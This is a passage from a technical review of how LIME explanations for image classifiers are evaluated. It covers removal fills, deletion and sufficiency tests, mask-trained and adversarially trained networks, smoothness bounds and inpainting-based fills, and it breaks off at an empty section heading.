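An explainer can also be trained directly on the test scores, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with a smoothed version of the deletion and insertion scores. This is a sensible way to find influential pixels under a given fill, but a good score on those tests is then weak evidence that the explanation would hold up under another removal method.

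The results on ViT-S still have some value despite the circularity. LIME computed its scores from copies with about half of the patches missing, whereas the ablation test starts with a complete photo and removes only a few patches at first. LIME's success shows that its scores also hold for nearly complete photos, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. The advantage over the sibling's explanation is also informative, because LIME dropped tokens for both. The comparison with the ResNet explanation is less fair, because LIME made that explanation with painted patches and the test then dropped tokens. It would be useful to explain ViT-S with painted patches as well and test that explanation by dropping tokens.

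### Removing segments or keeping only those segments

The choice of measure, like the choice of fill, can reverse a result. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls after removing the top segments, and sufficiency is how much of the score remains after keeping only those segments. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Suppose a classifier gives a dog photo a score of 0.5 if at least one ear is visible and adds 0.3 if the snout is visible, for a total of 0.8. One explanation names the left ear as the most important segment, and another names the snout. Removing the left ear changes nothing because the right ear is still there, while removing the snout lowers the score to 0.5. The snout is therefore the better answer by comprehensiveness. But the left ear alone gives a score of 0.5 and the snout alone only 0.3, so the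 ear is the better answer by sufficiency. (With equal weights, LIME gives the snout 0.3 and each ear 0.25.)

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests specify details that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, and that the choice of test therefore has to be justified by what the explanation is meant to show and how people will use it. For debugging, this seems right. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the dog's owner should remove the owner, and one who wants to know whether the dog alone is enough should remove everything except the dog. The choice of fill also needs to be justified, because a developer who asks about the owner rarely wants to know the effect of a black rectangle.

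### Telling a bad explanation from a bad test

When LIME does no better than a random order, as on ResNet-50, the fault may lie with the explanation or the test. Jain and colleagues largely blame the test, because blacking out patches introduces a bias that changes the predictions more than the content of the patches does. If blacking out any ten patches is enough to change the prediction, even a perfect explanation can't do better than a random order.

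*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two reference curves, one from removing segments in random order and the other from removing them in the order that scores best on the test, found by brute-force search. If the best order barely beats the random one, the test can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. If the best order does much better than random and LIME's order doesn't, the explanation is at fault.

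An exact search is infeasible with 196 patches, since there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 of them. One can approximate it by removing, at each step, the remaining patch that lowers the score most. The method of Fong and Vedaldi is also fairly close to an exact search, because it looks directly for patches whose blackening lowers the class score. It did no better than the random order on ResNet-50, which suggests that the test is at fault, though the optimiser may have found poor masks.

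Random removal is a common control in other studies too. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses it to show that the classifier's score falls in a deletion test both because information is lost and because removal creates isolated, unfamiliar pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) includes random pixel selection to check whether such pixels also affect the results of its own test.

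A test can also mislead because the fill leaves evidence that the classifier can still use. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) covered the bird in each of 1,000 photos and ran an Inception network on the results. The network still classified 26.4% of the photos correctly when they blurred the bird and 13.3% when they grayed it out. On another 2,000 photos, the average class probability was still 0.32 after they blurred the entire image. If a test uses this blur, a faithful explanation will often seem to fail, because the probability stays high even when the whole image is blurred.

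A simpler check, which doesn't need a second removal test, is whether the surrogate approximates the network's outputs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people, points out that LIME's explanations are meaningful only if it does. The paper uses 1,200 masks per image and keeps each superpixel with probability 0.7, so its masked copies stay closer to the original image than those of the standard LIME library.

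The tester should measure this fit on masks that the regression hasn't used. With 196 patches and 1,000 masks, even a surrogate fitted to pure noise would account for about 20% of the variance in the data it was fitted to, but none in new data. A poor fit on new masks is a good reason to discard an explanation, but a good fit is a weaker reason to trust one, because the surrogate may be accurately predicting the network's reaction to the fill.

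### The objection to unfamiliar inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue more generally against testing explanations on inputs unlike the training data. They find the usual objection too weak when the aim is to explain one trained model. That objection is that a fall in accuracy could come from lost information or from the strangeness of the input, but if replacing part of the input lowers the model's confidence, the replacement unambiguously caused the fall.

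Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations computed from altered inputs don't give people the kind of information they expect. People expect an explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. But the model has had no data to learn from about inputs with half their content replaced. Its output for such an input depends heavily on the random seed and the training settings, and so does any explanation computed from that output. Hase and colleagues call these explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. The same objection applies to the scores of an ablation test.

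In their example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, they replace the word with a placeholder that never occurred in training and measure how much the probability drops. Suppose the model gives "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the placeholder 0.50. The importance of "great" is then 0.45. A second model, trained on the same data with a different seed, might also give "great" 0.95 but give the placeholder 0.90. The importance would then be only 0.05, even though both models have learned the same thing about "great".

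Hase and colleagues measured the effect in text classifiers by comparing ordinary models with models also trained on copies of the texts with most words removed. For each model, they tried random sets of words to find those whose removal lowered confidence most. The drop was smaller for the second kind of model on every dataset in the main comparison. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, it shrank from 56 to 32 percentage points. This fits their argument, but models trained on incomplete texts may also have learned to classify with fewer words, which would reduce the drop even without any distortion.

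LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The comparison favours random search, which tries many random sets of words, measures the sufficiency of each and keeps the best, so it directly optimises the score being compared. LIME fits a general surrogate and doesn't optimise for sufficiency. It still had the best scores of the methods that rate each word separately. The result shows that LIME isn't a good way to find the smallest sufficient set of words, but this finding can't be applied directly to images.

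One of their findings does support token dropping as a way to test transformers. Of five ways to remove words, the two that disturbed ordinary models least were blocking attention to the words and replacing them with a placeholder. Blocking attention is close to what Jain and colleagues do with image patches. Cutting the words out of the text before it entered the network did worse, by up to 4.7 points of accuracy, perhaps because this shifts the positions of the words that follow.

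### Removing parts realistically

One answer to Hase and colleagues is to use images designed so that parts can be removed without making the result look strange. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, the software redraws the scene without it, which leaves no patch or artificial edge.

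Hesse and colleagues trained their networks on 50,000 such images and randomly removed parts in half of them. A bird without a beak may belong to several species, so during training they counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. Because the training included images with missing parts, they could measure the effect of each part on 500 test images without the distortion that unfamiliar images usually cause.

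They treated LIME's output as a map of highlighted and unhighlighted regions and counted a part as highlighted if enough of its pixels lay in the highlighted area. The results for three networks, where 1 is the best possible score, were as follows:

| | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same with only the highlighted parts | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Prediction changes without the highlighted parts | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
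| Irrelevant parts and objects left unhighlighted | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Overall completeness | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

(The overall score also includes a check against the parts that are known to be enough to identify the species.)

These are good results, and circularity can't explain them, because the test redrew the bird instead of hiding superpixels as LIME did. The regions LIME highlighted mostly mattered, even though its masked copies were unfamiliar to the networks, which had seen birds without beaks but none with superpixels painted over. Not every method scores this well, since Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method, reached only 0.74 for the same ResNet-50.

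Hesse and colleagues' experiment shows that LIME's procedure can find the right regions on a ResNet-50 under favourable conditions. It doesn't establish that the explanations in Jain and colleagues' experiment were sound and only their test was faulty. Hesse and colleagues' birds stand in simple scenes and have just five parts, and they chose the threshold for "highlighted" to give the best balance between missing relevant parts and including irrelevant ones. They acknowledge that their images don't represent all the difficulties of real photos. Their networks had also been trained on images of incomplete birds, which may have made the networks less sensitive to gaps in general.

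*FunnyBirds* also gives LIME a score of zero for correctness, which measures whether a method ranks the parts in the right order. Hesse and colleagues did not define importance scores for highlighted maps, so LIME's ranking was never tested. Someone who reads only the summary chart might mistake the zero for a complete failure. LIME computes a coefficient for each segment, which a future study could use to test the ranking.

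There is some reason to expect only modest correctness scores from LIME. The score is 0.5 for a ranking of regions unrelated to their measured effects and 1 for a perfect ranking. RISE, which like LIME hides random regions and records the class score, got 0.56 on ResNet-50 and 0.79 on ViT-B/16. Finding the regions that matter seems to be easier than ranking them. Hesse and colleagues found correctness to be a weakness of every method they examined, and suggest that a single number per region may be too simple a description of what the network does.

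### Why a sensible explanation can be wrong

Jain and colleagues noticed that LIME highlighted the foreground more often for ViT-S than for the standard ResNet-50, whose explanations often marked scattered pieces of background. The transformer's explanations are therefore more plausible, in that they agree better with what a person would look at, but they are not necessarily more faithful to how the model makes its predictions. As Jain and colleagues warn, the model might rely on features people wouldn't choose.

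Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier for telling huskies from wolves responded to snow, so the correct explanation looked odd. An explanation that highlighted the husky's eyes and ears would have looked reasonable but been wrong. The main reason to explain a classifier is to find such odd cases, so anyone who discards strange-looking explanations will discard the most valuable ones.

Some numerical tests have the same weakness. A localisation test checks whether the highlighted area matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. An explanation that highlights the dog scores well even if the classifier relied on the sofa. The test can also be easy to pass. Agarwal and Nguyen report that a box around the whole image, which requires no explanation, has an error of only 38.56% on their ImageNet photos, so it counts as correct for more than 60% of them.

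*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* notes that deletion and insertion tests don't assess whether the highlighted regions mean anything to a human reader. On a scanned letter, LIME might correctly highlight a superpixel that contains half of a signature and some blank paper. The explanation could pass every removal test, but the reader would still have to guess whether the classifier had responded to the signature, the paper or the position on the page.

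## Comparing standard and robustly trained models

Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to handle images with black patches, and LIME's explanations were better for this network than for a standard ResNet-50. This is the result we would expect if black patches make LIME's explanations of the standard network worse. But the newly trained network may also base its predictions on different parts of the photo, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the patches were the problem.

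Researchers use "robust" for two kinds of network. A mask-trained model is trained on images with whole regions missing. Adversarial training instead uses complete images with tiny changes to the pixel values, chosen to mislead the model as much as possible. LIME removes whole regions, as mask training does, so there is little reason to expect adversarial training to help LIME as much.

### How the two kinds of training work

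In ordinary training, a network sees a photo, and a number called the loss measures how far its answer is from the correct label. The training software then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all photos. Robust training replaces the loss on the original photo with one of these:

mask training: average over random masks of loss(photo with segments removed, correct label)

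adversarial training: maximum over changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 3 of loss(photo + δ, correct label)

Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Mask training makes large changes in random places, while adversarial training makes the worst change it can find within a small size limit.

For mask training, Jain and colleagues removed a random 50% of the 16-by-16 patches, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for ViT-S. All other settings matched those of the standard networks. Each network took about 20 hours to train on four GPUs.

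The adversarial settings come from Bansal and colleagues, who trained a robust GoogLeNet with a distance limit of 3, a step size of 0.5 and seven steps. At each step, the software finds the small pixel change that would raise the loss fastest and moves the image 0.5 in that direction. If the image is then more than 3 away from the original, the software moves it back to the limit. After seven steps, the network trains on the altered photo with its correct label. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

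A change of size 3 is hard to see. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of size 3 spread evenly across them alters each by 0.008, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

### Mask training

Mask training comes from remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 for evaluating explanation methods. They argue that removing pixels from a network's input is a fair test only if the network has learned from images with pixels removed, so ROAR trains new networks of the same architecture on such images. Jain and colleagues adapted the idea from single pixels to whole patches.

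Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that training new networks takes a lot of computation and, more seriously, that the retrained network is a different model. If a hospital wants to know why its classifier called a scan healthy, an explanation of a retrained copy may not apply to the classifier that produced the answer. The hospital could avoid this problem by using the mask-trained network for its diagnoses too, but it would then have to check that the new network is accurate enough on complete scans.

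As Jain and colleagues removed patches, the ResNet-50 retrained with masking kept its original predictions much longer than the standard one. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the standard and retrained versions behaved almost identically. Jain and colleagues conclude that this kind of transformer doesn't need retraining.

The explanations changed too. In the ablation test, which removes the highest-scoring patches first, all explanations did about as well as a random order on the standard ResNet-50. On the retrained one, their results differed clearly, and removing patches in the order given by the network's own LIME explanation changed predictions fastest. The results for ViT-S again stayed much the same after retraining.

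LIME also highlighted the foreground more often for the retrained ResNet-50 than for the standard one. This observation is based on example photos, with no count or score.

These are the most favourable conditions for a mask-trained network. Training removed half of the patches, as LIME does on average. The patches were the same size in both cases and, for ResNet-50, had the same black fill, so LIME's masked copies looked just like the training images. Other fills may not work as well. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, EfficientNet, whose training included grey patches, was far more accurate with grey squares than with black ones. A ResNet-50 trained with black patches may similarly remain sensitive to blue ones or to noise.

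The shape of the removed region is another limit. Random squares contain no information about the class, but a superpixel can follow an object's outline. If a training photo labelled "sunglasses" has a hole in the shape of sunglasses, the network can learn to predict the label from the hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that altering the training images isn't enough to stop networks from relying on mask shape. Training on squares avoids teaching the network to use the hole's shape, but it also doesn't train the network to ignore informative outlines, which may appear when LIME removes superpixels.

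In 2026, Sridhar and colleagues tested a version of mask training that takes less compute. They started with already trained vision transformers and trained them further on medical images, blacking out each patch with probability one half. They measured missingness bias as the divergence between the predicted classes on complete and masked images. After the extra training, the divergence was 0.0007 nats for brain scans, 0.027 for chest X-rays and 0.022 for images of breast tissue.

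Their results also cast some doubt on the claim that transformers don't need retraining. On one of these three collections, the unmodified transformer had a divergence of 0.17 nats, and blocking attention to the removed patches, as Jain and colleagues do, lowered it only to 0.15, so most of the bias remained. After further training, the divergence was at most 0.027 nats on any of the three. Jain and colleagues' conclusion may hold for ImageNet but not for scans, where one class is defined by the absence of a tumor or another finding. For such a class, part of the measured shift may be legitimate, since masking can hide the finding.

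Mask training helped less with language. After Sridhar and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions with missing words, a divergence of 0.17 nats remained on one set of questions and 0.15 nats on another. For images, the low divergence of their mask-trained transformers shows that the predictions are less distorted. The effect on LIME's rankings is still unknown, because they compared LIME explanations only between the unmodified model and one with corrected outputs.

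### Adversarial training

Bansal and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photos that all four networks classified correctly. For each photo, they changed one setting of an explanation method and measured how similar the resulting maps were. The table shows each network's accuracy on ImageNet and the average structural similarity of the maps, where 1 means identical.

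| | GoogLeNet, regular | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, regular | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.86% | 50.94% | 75.59% | 56.25% |
| SmoothGrad, new sample size | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's method, new seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| LIME, new seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sliding patch, new patch size | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

SmoothGrad averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the photo. The sliding-patch method covers one square at a time and records how far the class probability falls.

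Robust training clearly stabilized the methods that use gradients, which measure the network's sensitivity to small pixel changes. Even plain gradient maps became steadier. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to a photo, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the regular ones. This ratio overstates the improvement because the regular networks' average correlation was so small. It must have been below 0.03, since a correlation can't exceed 1.

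For LIME, the similarities in the table also rose, by 0.12 or 0.13. But across this measure and two others, Bansal and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the robust networks, with either 50 or 150 superpixels.

One of the other measures compares the directions of edges in two maps. Most edges in LIME's maps come from the outlines of the superpixels, which stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues use this to explain why the values were high for all networks, which left little room for improvement. The other measure, rank correlation, gives weak segments as much influence as strong ones. A robust network's map might keep the same few strong segments from run to run while the weak ones change places, which could raise structural similarity without raising rank correlation.

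Robust training also had little effect on how much LIME's quality scores varied. Bansal and colleagues report that quality scores varied 2.4 times less for robust networks, averaged over the methods and settings they tested. For LIME alone, their published figures for single photos give an average ratio of about 1.15. The typical variation in the Insertion score between seeds was 0.042 for both the standard and robust versions of ResNet-50.

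Bansal and colleagues suggest a likely reason: the robust networks had learned to resist changes to individual pixels, whereas LIME changes whole superpixels. The distances involved support this. With 50 superpixels, each covers about 1,000 pixels, or 3,000 colour values. If these values typically differ from the grey fill by 0.25, greying out one superpixel moves the image a distance of √3000 · 0.25, or about 14. Greying out 25 moves it about 68, while the attacks used in training moved it at most 3.

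This comparison doesn't show that the network must fail, because a large change in a harmless direction can matter less than a small one in the worst direction. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the table's result for Fong and Vedaldi's method, which became much steadier on robust networks even though it too alters whole regions, by blurring them. The method follows gradients to search for the best mask, and on robust networks the search settled within about ten steps instead of the usual 300. LIME and the sliding patch use only the network's outputs, so the benefit of adversarial training may depend more on whether a method uses gradients than on whether it removes regions.

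LIME filled removed regions with grey in all of these experiments. The experiments measured agreement between random seeds, which can be high even when a network reacts strongly to grey patches, because it can react the same way for every seed. Jain and colleagues provide more relevant evidence about the fill. They tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the same attack limit of 3, removing patches as before, and report that the results paralleled those of the standard ResNet-50, so the bias was still there. They don't say in the text whether it was somewhat smaller, and they didn't test LIME on this network.

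Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, by 19 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 18 for GoogLeNet. A user who needs resistance to attacks may accept that loss, but someone who only wants better LIME explanations would lose a lot of accuracy for an uncertain improvement.

*Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement* (2024) combines adversarial training with masking, using LIME to choose what to mask. On the small photos of CIFAR-10, the refined model classified 72.59% of images correctly under a weak attack, compared with 54.29% for the original model. These figures measure accuracy, not the reliability of explanations, and they don't separate the effects of the different parts of the training. The approach also depends on LIME's explanations being correct. If the fill makes LIME mark a harmless region as misleading, the training will teach the network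 to ignore useful evidence.

### What a smooth network can guarantee

Theory gives some support to the idea that robust networks have steadier explanations. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study methods that remove features, including LIME. They assume that the network is smooth in the following sense:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for any two images x and x′

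The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes. Suppose two photos are a distance *r* apart, and LIME uses the same fixed fill for both. After LIME removes the same segments from each, the copies differ only in the visible parts, so they are at most *r* apart and their scores differ by at most L · *r*.

With equal weights and enough masks, a LIME score is the average score with the segment visible minus the average score with it removed. Each average can change by at most L · r, so the LIME score can change by at most 2 · L · r. Across all *d* segments, the L2 distance between the old and new scores is at most 2 · √d · L · r, which matches the formula that Lin and colleagues prove for several related methods. They don't give a single formula for LIME, because its limit depends on the kernel, the penalty and the intercept.

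They also tested the effect of smoothness by training networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. On wine quality data and handwritten digits, more weight decay made explanations, including those from LIME, change less when the input changed slightly. The same trend appeared on photos for other removal methods, but they didn't test LIME there. Strong weight decay also lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on photos.

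The argument so far covers changes to the photo while the fill stays the same. It also extends to a change of fill, but the guarantee is then very weak. If LIME removes 98 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the copy with black patches and the copy with white ones are √(98 · 768), or about 274, apart. A LIME score could therefore change by up to 2 · 274 · L, or about 550 · L. Guaranteeing a change of no more than 0.1 would require L to be below 0.0002. But no two images of this size are more than 388 apart, so such a network's logit could vary by at most about 0.07 between any two images, which would make it useless as a classifier.

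This guarantee covers the worst case, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their own limits are often far too cautious, so a real network may well do better. Even with tighter limits, a smoother network can have smaller differences between explanations simply because its scores are smaller. In the linear example with the dog, the grass and the sky, dividing all weights by 100 makes both L and the difference between the black-fill and white-fill scores 100 times smaller, but the rankings still contradict each other exactly as before.

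This kind of shrinking can't fully explain Lin and colleagues' wine and digit results, because they found similar trends with correlation measures, which ignore the overall size of the scores. It is still important to compare rankings as well as raw differences when testing different fills on robust networks.

Adversarial training discourages rapid changes in a network's output near complete training photos. LIME's queries are much further from those photos, and a network's output can vary smoothly around a photo of a dog but change abruptly around the same photo with half of it painted black.

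### Whether the fill explains the difference

Training ResNet-50 on masked images changed its LIME explanations, and Jain and colleagues attribute the change to reduced missingness bias. Another possibility is that the retrained network relies on different evidence, and that LIME's explanations correctly reflect the difference.

This is quite plausible, because mask training rewards a network for using many clues. A network that recognises dogs only by the snout would lose that clue in about half of the training images. If it can also use an ear or a paw, each in a different patch, at least one of the three is visible in about seven out of eight images. Standard training does not reward this, and the standard network may rely on fewer clues or on different ones, such as the background.

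The two networks may use different features even if they make the same predictions on complete photos. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the first two input features always have the same value in the data. One model multiplies the first feature by 5 and ignores the second, while the other multiplies the second by 5 and ignores the first. The models make the same prediction on every real input, but replacing the first feature with a fixed value affects only the first model. Their explanations therefore differ because they use different features, even though their accuracy on real inputs is identical.

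The general result behind the example depends on *Q*, the probability that an input with removed features still belongs to the inputs on which two models are known to agree closely. If *Q* is near 1, the models' scores on the altered inputs must also be close, but if it is near 0, the result does not limit how much they can differ. For LIME with black patches, *Q* is presumably tiny when the models are known to agree only on ordinary photos. Two networks that agree on those photos may therefore get different explanations because they use different clues, because they react differently to black patches, or both.

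Some of Jain and colleagues' findings help to separate the accounts. The standard ResNet-50 often predicted "crossword puzzle" or "maze" for half-masked photos. Losing an important clue would not explain why the network predicted classes that look like the mask, so it must have been reacting to the black squares. This is good evidence that the fill distorts predictions, but weaker evidence that it distorts explanations, because LIME can still rank segments correctly if every black square has the same effect on the logit.

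The results for ViT-S also favour the fill as the explanation. If training on half-empty photos generally made networks use new evidence, the transformer's results should have changed too, but they hardly did. However, these results are averages over thousands of photos, and two networks' predictions can change at the same average rate as regions are removed even if the networks rely on different regions. ViT-S may also have used many clues from the start. Comparing its LIME maps before and after retraining, photo by photo, would be more informative.

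The shift towards the foreground fits both accounts equally well. LIME may have stopped giving weight to background patches because black squares there no longer affected the network's prediction, or because the network no longer used the background. The improved ablation test is ambiguous too. On the standard network, a random order did as well as LIME's. This could be because any black patches were enough to change the prediction, or because the network relied on faint evidence all over the photo, so that no small set of patches mattered much more than another.

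Jain and colleagues could also run the ablation test on the retrained network using the standard ResNet-50's explanation, which was not among the four they tested. If removing its top patches changed predictions much faster than removing patches in a random order, LIME must have found evidence that the standard network uses, despite the black fill, and the two networks must share some of that evidence.

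Similar explanations would not prove that two networks use the same evidence, either. Bansal and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.239 between the plain gradient maps of regular and robust versions of a network. When they processed the regular network's map with guided backpropagation, a method that keeps only positive signals, the similarity rose to 0.377, although the networks themselves had not changed.

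### Varying the training and the fill together

Separating the two accounts requires varying both the training and the fill. In the earlier example of the dog and its owner, covering the owner lowered the standard network's "dog" logit by 3 with a black fill and by 1 with a gray one. Suppose a black fill lowers a mask-trained network's "dog" logit by only 1. From the black fill alone, one can't tell whether the owner matters less to the mask-trained network or the black patch disrupts it less.

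A gray fill helps to decide. If the drop is 1 for the mask-trained network too, the networks agree under gray and disagree only under black, which points to the fill. Now suppose instead that gray had lowered the standard network's logit by 3, just as black did. The gap between the networks would then be 2 under both fills, which suggests that they really treat the owner differently. One can calculate the difference as

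[standard with black − standard with gray] − [mask-trained with black − mask-trained with gray]

This is (3 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 2 in one case and (3 − 3) − (1 − 1) = 0 in the other. Importance that stays the same across fills cancels, leaving the effect of mask training on the network's sensitivity to the choice between black and gray. But a reaction that both fills cause equally also cancels, so if the sharp edges of black and gray patches disturb the standard network, the result can be zero even though both explanations are distorted. The comparison therefore needs fills with few edges, such as blur, and others with a very different texture, such as noise.

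A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that runs LIME on both standard and robustly trained image classifiers and also varies the fill. Sridhar and colleagues come closest, but they tried mask training and a mean-colour fill as separate remedies, so they didn't test how a mask-trained model responds to a new fill.

A suitable experiment could look like this:

| | Settings |
|---|---|
| Training | Standard, mask-trained with black, mask-trained with a mix of fills |
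| Copies of each network | Three, from different random seeds |
| Fills for LIME | Black, dataset mean, blue, noise, blur |
| Masks | Two independent sets of 1,000, the same two for every network and fill |

The training fills should leave out at least one of the fills that LIME uses, to test whether the network has learned to ignore removed regions in general or only those filled in ways it has seen. Some training photos should stay complete, because otherwise the complete photo that LIME explains could become unfamiliar to the network. Hesse and colleagues also left half of their bird images complete.

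The repeated masks and seeds are needed as controls. Comparing two runs with the same network and fill but different masks shows how much disagreement comes from sampling. Comparing two networks with the same training but different seeds shows how much explanations vary from one training run to another. Without the second control, one might attribute a difference to mask training when any new training run would have caused it.

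If the fill is the main cause, the top-ranked segments should change with the fill on the standard networks and stay nearly the same on the networks trained with a mix of fills. If the networks use different evidence, each should give similar explanations under every fill, but standard and mask-trained networks should disagree more than two copies with the same training do. A network trained only with black might also give consistent results across seeds with black but inconsistent ones with blue or noise. Its good score in Jain and colleagues' ablation test would then apply only to black patches. Even on a well-trained network, some disagreement between plain colours would be correct, as it was for the linear classifier. The experiment would most likely find both effects, and its main use would be to measure the size of each.

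The experiment would be practical to run. Nine networks, five fills and two sets of masks make 90,000 queries per photo, or 45 million for 500 photos. Jain and colleagues report that ResNet-50 processes 128 images in about 0.039 seconds on a single older GPU, so the queries would take around four hours, plus the time to prepare the masked images. Training nine networks at 20 hours each would take about seven and a half days on their four GPUs. A first check would need no new training, since one could repeat LIME on the ResNet-50 that Jain and colleagues have already mask-trained with black, using the same eight colours they used for the standard one.

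## Reducing the distortion without retraining the classifier

Mask training produces a new network, so it doesn't help explain an answer that an existing classifier has already given. Without changing the existing classifier's weights, it is still possible to fill the removed regions with more realistic content, exclude them from the network's calculations, or correct the output scores. Token dropping already excludes the removed regions in a vision transformer, but other networks and other kinds of access to the network require other methods.

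### Painting in realistic content

Agarwal and Nguyen created LIME-G, a version of LIME that fills in the removed segments instead of greying them out. It passes the photo and the mask to an inpainter, a generative network that fills holes in photos with content that fits the surroundings. The masks, the classifier and the regression stay the same. Agarwal and Nguyen tested LIME-G on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for Places365, a collection of scene photos. They paired each classifier with a DeepFill-v1 inpainter trained on the same collection.

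Filling the removed segments with painted content skewed the predictions much less than filling them with grey. Agarwal and Nguyen masked 200 photos in 500 ways each and recorded the top class for all 100,000 copies. With grey segments, about 20.5% of the copies fell into three of the 1000 classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). With painted segments, the predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes.

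The explanations also became more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran both methods five times on 1,000 photos from each collection, with 500 new masks per run, and compared the resulting maps. The exact figures come from the supplement, Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining an image classifier’s decisions using generative models*. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Photos and number of superpixels | Structural similarity, grey | Structural similarity, painted | Rank correlation, grey | Rank correlation, painted |
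|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, 150 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Places365, 50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Places365, 150 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

A photo of a kuvasz, a large white dog, suggests why. The classifier gave the grey copies a kuvasz probability near zero whichever regions were left visible, and labelled four of the five printed examples "paper towel", so the regression had little but noise to fit. The painted copies often kept a high probability, which fell when the dog's eye was missing, and LIME-G marked the eye in every run. Some of this advantage may depend on explaining probabilities rather than logits, because a logit can still change when the eye is removed even if the probability is practically zero.

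Stable explanations can still be wrong, so Agarwal and Nguyen also tested accuracy on 2,000 photos from each collection. On ImageNet, the localisation error fell from 28.05% to 26.55%, or by about 30 photos out of 2,000, but localisation is weak evidence of faithfulness. The deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.136 to 0.117 on ImageNet and from 0.192 to 0.158 on Places365. Random maps scored 0.208 and 0.215. The two methods were about equal on another test, which checks whether the classifier recognises the highlighted part of the photo on its own.

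The deletion result is the most convincing of these. The test sets pixels to zero, which in this software probably turns them the same grey that ordinary LIME used as its fill. LIME-G still did better, even though sharing a fill with the test would be expected to favour ordinary LIME.

### When the inpainter restores the object

Balasubramanian and Feizi object that an inpainter may put back what the mask removed. If a dog's snout is missing, the inpainter is most likely to fill the gap with a snout.

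Inpainting can weaken the snout's score and also give a score to a region that has no effect on the classifier. Suppose the snout adds 3 to the "dog" logit and the ear adds nothing, but the inpainter repaints a missing snout whenever an ear is visible. A copy then loses the 3 points only if both the snout and the ear are removed. If all copies are weighted equally, those with the snout average 3 points from it and those without it average 1.5, so the snout's LIME score is the difference, 1.5. The ear also scores 1.5, by the same calculation. LIME-G would therefore show the classifier relying equally on both, although the ear affects only the inpainting.

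The inpainter can also add evidence for the class to the background. Agarwal and Nguyen had DeepFill-v1 repaint everything except the bird in 50 photos, and the new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. When DeepFill-v1 filled in the bird and could see the whole background, the results looked realistic. LIME's masks usually fall somewhere between these two cases, removing about half of the bird and half of the background. If the inpainter replaces a patch of grass with feathers, the "bird" score may rise, which would make the grass seem to count against "bird".

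The stability results show some sign of this. The photos on which LIME-G was less stable than LIME mostly showed birds and medium-sized objects, and the classifier still gave the original class a high probability on the painted copies of such photos. The inpainter may have restored the objects, or the pieces left visible may have been enough for the classifier to recognize them.

Even when the inpainter could see the whole background, the classifier still identified 8.9% of 1,000 photos correctly after the bird was painted over, compared with 13.3% for grey fill and 4.4% for noise. These figures don't establish which fill removes a bird most cleanly, because noise may lower accuracy partly by confusing the network, and backgrounds can also reveal the species.

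A more capable inpainter would still tend to restore the parts that were removed, since the most realistic way to complete a dog without a snout is to give it one. Users should look at a few dozen inpainted copies, especially those in which most of the object was removed, and check whether the inpainter has restored it.

Inpainting is also slow. On a GPU, DeepFill-v1 takes 0.2 seconds per 512 by 512 pixel image, or over three minutes for 1,000 masked copies. On a CPU, it takes 1.5 seconds per image, or 25 minutes for the same number. ResNet-50 scores that many copies in less than a second. The inpainter must also suit the images. For brain scans, someone might have to train one first, and if the training scans were mostly healthy, it would tend to fill the removed regions with healthy tissue.

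### Keeping a convolutional network on the visible pixels

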